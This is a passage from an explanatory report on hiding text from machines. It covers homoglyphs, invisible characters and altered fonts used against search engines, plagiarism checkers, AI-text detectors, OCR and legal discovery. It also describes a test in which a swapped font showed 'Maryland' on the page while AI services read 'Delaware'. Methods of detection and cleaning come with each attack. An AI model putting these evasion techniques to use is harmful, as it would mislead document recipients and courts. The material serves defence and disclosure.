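Altered text also affects the automatic page summaries that search engines may show. Boucher and colleagues altered 500 news articles completely, then removed as many of the changes as they could while keeping the summary very different from the original one. They measured the difference with BLEU, which compares short runs of words and is 1 for identical texts. The average score was about 0.1 for the model they used to choose the changes and below 0.2 for two others. A summary can differ from the original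 summary without being wrong. In an example that scored 0.21, both summaries describe the same man secretly filming the same woman.

### Altered words in embedding search

One altered word should harm embedding search less than an exact-term index, because the rest of the passage still contributes to the vector. The damage would probably be greater if the altered word was a person's name and someone searched for that name.

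*Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) gives some evidence that the damage can extend to retrieval. It describes an attack on systems that check a claim by retrieving evidence and judging whether it supports the claim. The attack inserted homoglyphs, invisible characters and control characters into the evidence, choosing them by their effect on a BERT classifier that judged claims. The changes often fell on names and main verbs, which connect evidence to a claim, so they indirectly affected retrieval as well. An attack designed to disrupt retrieval might do more harm. But the models date from 2022 or earlier, so this is weak evidence about the embedding models in use now.

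### Plagiarism checkers and detectors of AI text

A plagiarism checker is also a kind of search engine, because it looks for earlier texts that match a new one. Boucher and colleagues took 50 quotations, altered every character, and pasted them into the plagiarism checker of Grammarly, a popular writing tool. They tried each kind of change except deletion, which the browser carries out before the text reaches Grammarly. The checker flagged none of the altered quotations. They don't report how many it recognised unaltered, though the checker would be of little use if it missed many well-known quotations.

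Look-alike letters also defeat programs that try to detect AI-written text. *SilverSpeak* (2024) tested them against seven such detectors on five collections of text and scored each detector with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when a detector is always right and 0 when it does no better than chance. Every detector's score fell to about 0, although the share of letters that had to change varied by detector.

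*Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026), which uses homoglyphs to disguise who wrote a text, describes a study of AI-text detectors in which the attackers replaced 5, 10, 15 or 20 per cent of the characters, or every character that had a look-alike. It explains that a detector splits an altered word into more and smaller tokens. Many detectors rely on AI-written text having predictable tokens. The tokens of an altered word are harder to predict, so the text looks less machine-written.

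These attacks are easy to detect by checking the code points. Replacing 5 per cent of the characters in a 6,000-character English essay leaves 300 foreign letters, which no student would type by accident. A checker could flag the essay without working out the original text. The problem is harder for a search engine because it must match the altered word with the ordinary one, and the altered word may contain only one foreign letter.

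### Turning the text back, one step at a time

Search engines treat some different characters as equal. A search for "rents" finds "Rents" because the engine converts both to the same case before comparing them. W3C's *Character Model for the World Wide Web* (2026), a draft from the organisation that sets web standards, calls this case folding and warns that it loses information. In German, for example, it turns "ß" into "ss", and nobody can tell afterwards which one the writer used. Defences against hidden characters also convert text before comparing it, and they lose information too.

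Suppose a company's report contains the word "profit", stored with a Cyrillic "о", a zero-width space, and the ligature "ﬁ", a single character that joins "f" and "i". The ligature may not be an attempt to hide the word, since typesetting programs often use it. Three steps restore the ordinary word.

| Step | Stored characters |
|---|---|
| Original | p, r, Cyrillic о, zero-width space, ﬁ, t |
| Remove invisible characters | p, r, Cyrillic о, ﬁ, t |
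| Normalise | p, r, Cyrillic о, f, i, t |
| Map look-alikes | p, r, o, f, i, t |

Unicode normalisation converts equivalent text into one form. An "é" can be one code point or an "e" followed by a combining accent, and the NFC form turns both into the single code point. Another form, NFKC, also replaces characters that differ from ordinary ones mainly in style, such as superscripts and ligatures. It would split the "ﬁ" ligature in "proﬁt" into two letters, which NFC would leave unchanged.

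Neither normalisation form changes the Cyrillic "о", because Unicode treats it as a separate letter, not another way of writing the Latin one. The Unicode Consortium's *Normalization* notes that most characters stay the same under normalisation. In *confusable detection without nfkc*, the blogger paultendo counted about 613 characters that look like Latin letters and that NFKC leaves unchanged. An engine that removes invisible characters and normalises everything else would therefore still miss "profit" in this report.

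The last step needs a table of look-alikes. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard, publishes one with the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026). It gives each character a prototype, so that the Cyrillic "с" becomes "c" and "œ" becomes "o" followed by "e". To compare two strings, a program computes what the standard calls a skeleton for each:

1. It puts the characters in the order in which they appear on the screen.
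2. It separates accented letters into letters and accents.
3. It removes invisible characters.
4. It replaces each remaining character with its prototype, and separates any accents again.

If the skeletons are equal, the strings are confusable. The order of the steps matters. A program that only deleted the direction control from the reordered "increase" would be left with "esaercni", which a search for "increase" would still miss. Deletion controls need separate treatment. In "incX, backspace, rease", the program has to remove both the backspace and the X, because removing only the backspace leaves "incXrease".

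### What the cleaning costs in other languages

Each step can damage legitimate text. In an example from the Unicode Consortium, a Persian word means "a letter" with a zero-width non-joiner and "names of" without it. The standard recommends keeping joiners where they affect how letters connect and disallowing them elsewhere. That advice is for names such as usernames, but a search engine could also follow it by dropping joiners between Latin letters, where they do nothing useful, and keeping those in Persian.

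NFKC causes trouble even in English. It turns "10⁵" into "105", so a search for one number also finds the other. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) says that NFKC and a related form "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text".

Look-alike mapping has the biggest drawback, because many ordinary words in one alphabet resemble words in another. The Russian word "сор", meaning litter, has the same skeleton as the English "cop". If an engine indexed only skeletons, a search for "cop" would also return Russian pages containing "сор". The table also merges characters within English. It maps the digit 1 to a lowercase "l" and "m" to "rn", so "yam" and "yarn" would become the same term.

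*confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, by paultendo, describes characters that the look-alike table and NFKC convert differently. One is the long "ſ" of old printed books, which NFKC turns into "s" but the table turns into "f", the letter it resembles. A library with eighteenth-century texts would have to apply NFKC before the table, or "ſent" would enter the index as "fent".

An engine could avoid most of this by applying the look-alike table only to words that mix alphabets, which the standard distinguishes from words written in just one. This would repair "profit" with a Cyrillic "о" and leave "сор" alone. The rule fails when an attacker can write the whole word in Cyrillic, as with "ѕсоре" for "scope". Many English words, including "increase" and "profit", contain letters with no close Cyrillic match, so an attacker has to mix alphabets to alter them. For the others, the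 engine could check the surrounding text, since a lone Cyrillic word in an English sentence is unusual. That check would still flag some legitimate words, and the Unicode Consortium warns that simply testing whether a word has a look-alike in another alphabet flags many.

As with accents, an engine can also index the cleaned terms alongside the originals. An exact match could then rank above a match that depends on the skeleton, which would put the pages about litter well below those about the police. Storing both sets of terms makes the index larger. The engine also has to recompute every stored skeleton when the look-alike table changes, which can happen with each version of Unicode.

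*ICU analyzer*, part of Elastic's documentation, describes an add-on for Elasticsearch that normalises text before indexing it. Its default setting combines NFKC with case folding, which by Unicode's definition also removes most invisible characters. The add-on should therefore block the zero-width changes that worked in 2023, but it would still leave homoglyphs in place. Boucher and colleagues don't mention using it, so their results probably describe Elasticsearch without the add-on.

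Their simplest proposal is to warn users by highlighting suspicious characters in the search box. A short pattern-matching rule can detect invisible characters, direction controls and selected homoglyphs in a query. The warning would alert the person who copied the altered drug name, but it would not help someone who types an ordinary query and never learns that an altered page exists. To make hidden documents findable, the engine would need to clean their text when indexing them.

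Rereading each page with OCR would make a table unnecessary. In the *Bad Characters* tests, OCR undid every invisible, reordering and deletion change and most homoglyphs, but it lowered translation scores on unaltered text by 6.2 per cent. It has an advantage over cleaning the stored characters when a PDF's fonts draw one ordinary letter but the stored text contains another, because a cleaning program would find nothing unusual in that text.

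## Disclosed documents that can be read but not searched

In a US lawsuit, each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents, a process called discovery. The lawyers who receive them often can't read them all, so they search for the names, dates and phrases that matter. Their opponents prepare the files and may not want some documents found. If search misses a word, that could affect the outcome of the case, even if the word is readable to anyone who opens the page.

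### How lawyers search a large disclosure

*Toward a New Jurisprudence of Information Retrieval* (Baron, 2008) reports that a settlement between US states and the tobacco industry put almost ten million paper documents into a repository. Most of them later went through OCR and onto public websites, where anyone can search them.

Lawyers in court cases commonly search documents for a list of keywords, which the two sides may negotiate or a judge may impose. When prosecutors charged a State Department employee with taking gifts to speed up visas, the government searched its files for terms such as "expedite*", where the asterisk stands for any ending.

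Keyword searches miss many documents even when every letter is right. *Using Keyword Search Terms in E-Discovery* (Fordham, 2009) describes a well-known 1985 study of a case about a train that failed to stop at the end of the line. The legal team believed they had found more than 75 per cent of the relevant documents, but they had found only about 20 per cent. The two sides used different words for the same event, such as "disaster" and "the unfortunate situation". When a search finds nothing, a lawyer therefore has ordinary explanations, such as different wording, to consider before suspecting the OCR.

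Keyword search works better for a specific person or date, according to a guide from the Sedona Conference, a legal research group, that Baron quotes. A name is usually spelled the same way each time, while people describe an accident in many different words. Lawyers therefore have good reason to trust an exact search for a name, so text recognition can do a lot of harm when it misreads one.

### What the rules require

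*Rule 34* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs requests for documents in US federal courts. A party that asks for electronic documents may specify the form it wants. If it doesn't, the other side must supply them as it ordinarily keeps them or in a "reasonably usable" form. The same wording appears in FindLaw's *eDiscovery Federal Rule 34*, which reflects the 2015 amendments. In 2006, the committee responsible for the rule added a note that a party that keeps its information in a searchable form should not hand it over in a form that removes or significantly degrades the ability to search it.

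Judges have often ruled against parties that disclosed documents in forms that were hard to search or read. Morgan Lewis' *Reasonably Usable Form for ESI* describes a 2010 case in which a company supplied the contents of a database as PDFs without searchable text. The company argued that nobody had asked for a particular format, but the judge ordered it to supply a fully searchable version and pay the other side's costs for the motion. In *Court Orders Defendant to Re-Produce Documents Previously Produced as TIFF Images* (2008), a defendant that had supplied only page images had to provide its choice of the original files, another searchable format, or software for searching the images. Sidley's *Haywood v. Wexford Health Sources, Inc* covers a 2021 decision against a company that had turned spreadsheets into PDFs with unreadable column headings and hundreds of empty pages.

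But a party that does not ask for searchable text may not get it. Sidley's *E-Discovery Update* (2023) reports that a New York federal court refused to make defendants supply all their documents again in searchable form. The plaintiff had not specified a format, and the court considered the original files reasonably usable.

Detailed agreements or orders can prevent such disputes. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *ESI Protocol Order* (2026), issued in a class action, requires the parties to supply most documents as black-and-white images of at least 300 dots per inch, each with a text file. The text of an electronic document comes directly from the original file where possible. A party may use OCR for paper documents but must then take "all reasonable steps" to make it accurate. The clause sets no maximum error rate and acknowledges that some originals are too poor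 for accurate OCR.

The SEC's *Data Delivery Standards* (2026) require companies that send documents to the US financial regulator to include copies of the original files with all electronic productions. If the regulator agrees to accept PDFs, their embedded text must include "all discernible words".

Under either set of requirements, the side that hands over a document also supplies the text that the other side will probably search.

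### Marks added before printing

In *When Vision Fails*, Boucher and colleagues suggest that a legal team could add accents and similar marks to the text of documents before printing them for the other side. The recipients could read the pages, but their OCR software would misread the marked words, so their searches would miss those words.

This is only a proposal. Boucher and colleagues cite no case of anyone doing it, and they tested neither printed pages nor keyword searches. To test it properly, researchers would need to print marked documents, scan them as a law firm would, run the firm's usual OCR software on the scans, and search for chosen names.

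The usual disclosure rules would also make the attack harder. The Massachusetts order requires electronic documents to come with text from the original file, so a team that printed a document and supplied only OCR text would violate it. If the team added the marks to the file itself, the extracted text would contain them as separate code points, which the recipient could delete before searching. The attack would therefore work best on documents that exist only on paper, but someone would have to alter the paper or the scan, which is tampering with evidence rather than just choosing an inconvenient format.

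Black-and-white scans narrow the options further because they would remove most of the faint grey shading that fooled Tesseract in 2018, though accents and solid dots would probably survive. A single dot might pass for dirt, but a ring over one "r" in a letter written in English would look odd to anyone who opened it, and the lawyers who supplied the letter would struggle to explain the ring as an accident.

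Some litigants have a motive to hide documents they disclose. The committee's 1980 note on Rule 34 quotes a bar association report that it was "apparently not rare" for parties to deliberately mix critical documents with others to obscure their significance. Burying a document this way takes no technical skill. Altering its words would have the advantage of secrecy, because a lawyer can see when there are a million pages to read but not when a search has missed a document.

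### Random errors and chosen ones

Random OCR errors rarely hide a document that repeats an important name. Suppose the software misreads 2 per cent of characters and the name has ten letters. An exact search finds a given mention only if all ten letters are right, which has a probability of

$$0.98^{10} \approx 0.82$$

so it misses about 18 per cent of mentions. If the name appears three times, the search misses the document only when all three mentions contain an error. If the errors are independent, the probability of this is 0.183³, or about 0.6 per cent. The table gives the same calculation for other error rates.

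| Characters misread | Chance of missing one mention | Chance of missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 18% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 40% | 6% |
| 10% | 65% | 28% |

The error rate in the last row is realistic for poor scans, since one of the studies described earlier found a similar rate in raw English OCR text. At that rate, repetition gives much less protection.

Real errors aren't independent of each other. If a typeface makes "rn" look like "m", the software may misread every "Bernstein" in a document the same way, and a search for the name will then miss the document even if it appears three times. But errors can also cluster on a damaged part of the page and leave the rest intact. Repushko and Chepel thought this made real errors less harmful than random ones in their papyrus tests. Their results are averages, so they offer little assurance to a lawyer whose case depends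 on finding one document.

A search can find a document if OCR reads just one mention of the search term correctly, so an attacker must alter every mention to hide it. If each alteration independently has a 90 per cent chance of working, a document with three mentions has a 73 per cent chance (0.9³) of staying hidden, and one with ten mentions has a 35 per cent chance. The attacker could improve these odds by running OCR on the altered pages and redoing any alterations that failed, though the recipient's software may correctly read text that the attacker's software misread.

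Hiding a whole subject would be harder than hiding one document. Suppose a name appears in 200 letters and the attacker hides 199 of them. A lawyer who finds the remaining letter may learn a project name or a date from it, and then search for that. The attacker has to guess in advance which words the other side will search for.

### Missing text without altered letters

Litigants have made documents hard to search much more simply, by producing them as page images. In *Bray & Gillespie Management LLC v. Lexington Insurance Company* (2009), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, a resort owner sued its insurer over hurricane damage. The insurer had asked for electronic documents in their original formats but received page images, with 108,845 documents on one disc and at least 721,331 pages on seven others. The discs had no searchable text and almost no metadata,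 such as authors and dates.

The resort owner's lawyers said that the company had printed its emails and that its former lawyers had scanned the printouts. The company had actually copied the files electronically, and its lawyers had access to a database containing the missing information. The judge found the explanation false and concluded that the company or its agents had "deliberately manipulated" the files to withhold what the insurer had requested. To search the images, the insurer would have had to run OCR on them, and the judge noted that its searches would then have been only as good as the OCR. According to *Court Imposes Sanctions on Plaintiff and Counsel* (2009), the order required the resort owner to give access to the database and required an attorney and his law firm to pay the defendant's costs.

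Gilliland's *Printing ESI & Scanning It Is Not OK* describes a 2012 case in which a company first supplied a single PDF without searchable text. After the other side complained, the company sent four more, each of poor quality and hundreds of pages long. Nobody altered any letters in either case. The recipients could see at once that they had no text to search, so they could complain.

A document can lose its searchable text without anyone trying to mislead a court, as happened with the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 US presidential election. The US Department of Justice released the report in April 2019 with many passages blacked out. According to the PDF Association's *Even with OCR, the Mueller Report PDF isn't fully searchable*, the department had printed the redacted report and scanned it, so the released file contained only images.

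Readers could run OCR on the file themselves, but the results were unreliable. The PDF Association, which promotes the PDF format, tried the OCR in Adobe Acrobat and found that it missed or garbled text close to the blacked-out areas. OCR software has difficulty separating text from other marks on a page, such as a large black box beside a line. Its article shows examples from the first few pages and describes the problem as pervasive, but it doesn't count the lost words.

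The department could have avoided this by releasing the redacted file without printing it. The PDF Association argues that printing and scanning did not make the redactions any more secure. The New York Times rebuilt every page to make the report fully searchable. The project credited 22 people, and the rebuilt pages still did not exactly match the originals.

Redaction causes a similar problem in lawsuits. A production protocol published by New Jersey Courts requires a party that redacts a document to run OCR on the redacted image and supply that text instead of the original file's text. This makes sense because the original text would still contain the blacked-out words, but it replaces perfect text with OCR text, in which the black boxes may cause errors. In principle, a party could cause such errors by drawing the boxes needlessly close to important words, though the PDF Association's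 article doesn't suggest that the department did so.

### A page that shows "Maryland" and stores "Delaware"

An altered font can make the searchable text of an electronic document differ from what readers see, even without an OCR error. The file stores code points, and the font contains the shape to draw for each one. Word and PDF files can include their own fonts so that pages look the same on every computer. If someone changes the font so that the code point for "D" draws an "M", readers see "M" but search and copying use "D".

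Tritium's *Noroboto* (2026) describes a demonstration by a group called LegalQuants and the makers of a document program for lawyers. They first replaced all the letters in a document with code points that have no standard meaning, taken from Unicode's Private Use Areas. Their font displayed these as the original letters, so the page looked normal, but text copied from it was meaningless.

ChatGPT 5.5 recovered the text from an early version by solving it as a simple cipher, since each letter always had the same replacement, and by reading the letters' original names, which the developers had left in the font. The developers then removed the names and gave each letter four replacements, chosen at random, with slightly different shapes. This seemed to stop the model from solving the cipher, but the strongest models still read the document by rendering the page as an image and running OCR on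 it.

A document made entirely of nonsense gives software an obvious reason to look at the page. So the developers tried hiding only one term of a confidentiality agreement, the one that extended the duties to "successors and assigns". When they asked about a term like this, some AI services, particularly cheaper ones, gave the wrong answer for the Word file.

Replacing one ordinary word with another worked best. In this example, the page showed "Maryland" as the state whose law governed the agreement, while the file stored "Delaware":

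| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page shows | M | a | r | y | l | a | n | d |
| File stores | D | e | l | a | w | a | r | e |

The stored "a" has to look like a "y" in the fourth position and like an "a" in the sixth. One font can't do both, so this word needs at least two fonts. When given the Word file, every service the developers tried reported that Delaware law applied, and most also used the stored text in the PDF. Tritium doesn't say how many services it tested. It says it found an earlier paper on the subject, from May 2025, during the project.

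The developers tested AI services, not keyword searches, but an exact search for "Maryland" would miss the agreement, and a search for "Delaware" would find it. The usual production format would not fix this. Under an arrangement like the Massachusetts order, the recipient would get an image that showed "Maryland" and a text file, taken directly from the original, that contained "Delaware". Taking text from the original file normally avoids OCR errors, but here it would preserve the false word.

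Printing the agreement and running OCR on it would restore "Maryland", as it would if the word contained look-alike letters. Tritium proposes a quicker check that examines the font instead of each page. The program draws 80 letters and digits in the font, runs OCR on the picture, and subtracts the character error rate from 1 to get an accuracy score. It treats any score below 1 as suspicious. If the font swaps capital "M" and "D" and the OCR makes no errors, two of the 80 characters differ and the score is 0.975. A legitimate but ornate font could also score below 1, and Tritium says detection isn't guaranteed. Because the test covers only unaccented letters and digits, an attacker could leave those correct and assign the wrong shapes to other code points.

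### What a recipient can check

A recipient can run OCR on the page images and compare the result with the supplied text. This should expose a misleading font, since the OCR output would contain "Maryland" where the supplied text has "Delaware". It should also expose missing passages and most look-alike or invisible characters. But if the supplied text also came from OCR, a dot or accent may have caused the same error in both versions, even if different programs produced them. The comparison would then miss the error.

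Using two different OCR programs makes a shared error less likely, as the 2018 images that fooled Tesseract but not other programs suggest. But if each program misreads 2 per cent of characters in different places, they will disagree about 80 times on a page of 2,000 characters, which is too many for a firm to review across a million pages. The firm could instead search both versions and review only the documents that match in at least one. If the errors are independent, the chance of missing a single ten-letter name would fall from 18 per cent to about 3 per cent. The search would still miss text that neither program can read, and the PDF Association doubted that any program would capture all the text in the Mueller report.

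Fuzzy search takes less effort. If the software misreads 2 per cent of characters, always by substituting one character for another, allowing one wrong letter raises the chance of finding a ten-letter name from 82 to 98 per cent. Allowing two raises it to 99.9 per cent. An attacker can respond by altering more letters, and each extra edit the search allows brings in more unrelated words. Fuzzy search also can't find missing text, and no sensible limit on edits would match words as different as "Maryland" and "Delaware", which are seven edits apart.

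People can also take a random sample of pages and compare the image of each page with its recognised text, since the image alone will seem normal. If 1 per cent of the pages contain altered words, a sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only one page in 10,000 does, the chance falls to about 3 per cent. Sampling is useful for detecting a widespread problem, such as a bad scanner or a font used throughout a company's contracts, but not for finding a single hidden letter.

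The remaining check is to ask for the native files, the originals in formats such as Word. These can reveal whether someone added marks before printing, and their text doesn't depend on OCR. They don't help with a misleading font, which may be in the Word file itself. A paper document has no native file, but the recipient can ask to inspect the original.

Getting native files may also require knowing which documents to ask for. Under the Massachusetts order, a party that wants a native file outside the categories supplied automatically must identify the document by its page number in the production and explain why it needs the original. A lawyer can't do that for a letter no search has found. The other checks can help by turning up a few suspicious pages, which would give the lawyer specific documents to name and a reason to ask for more. Companies that send documents to the SEC must include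 native copies of electronic files from the start, so its staff can compare the versions without first finding the altered one.
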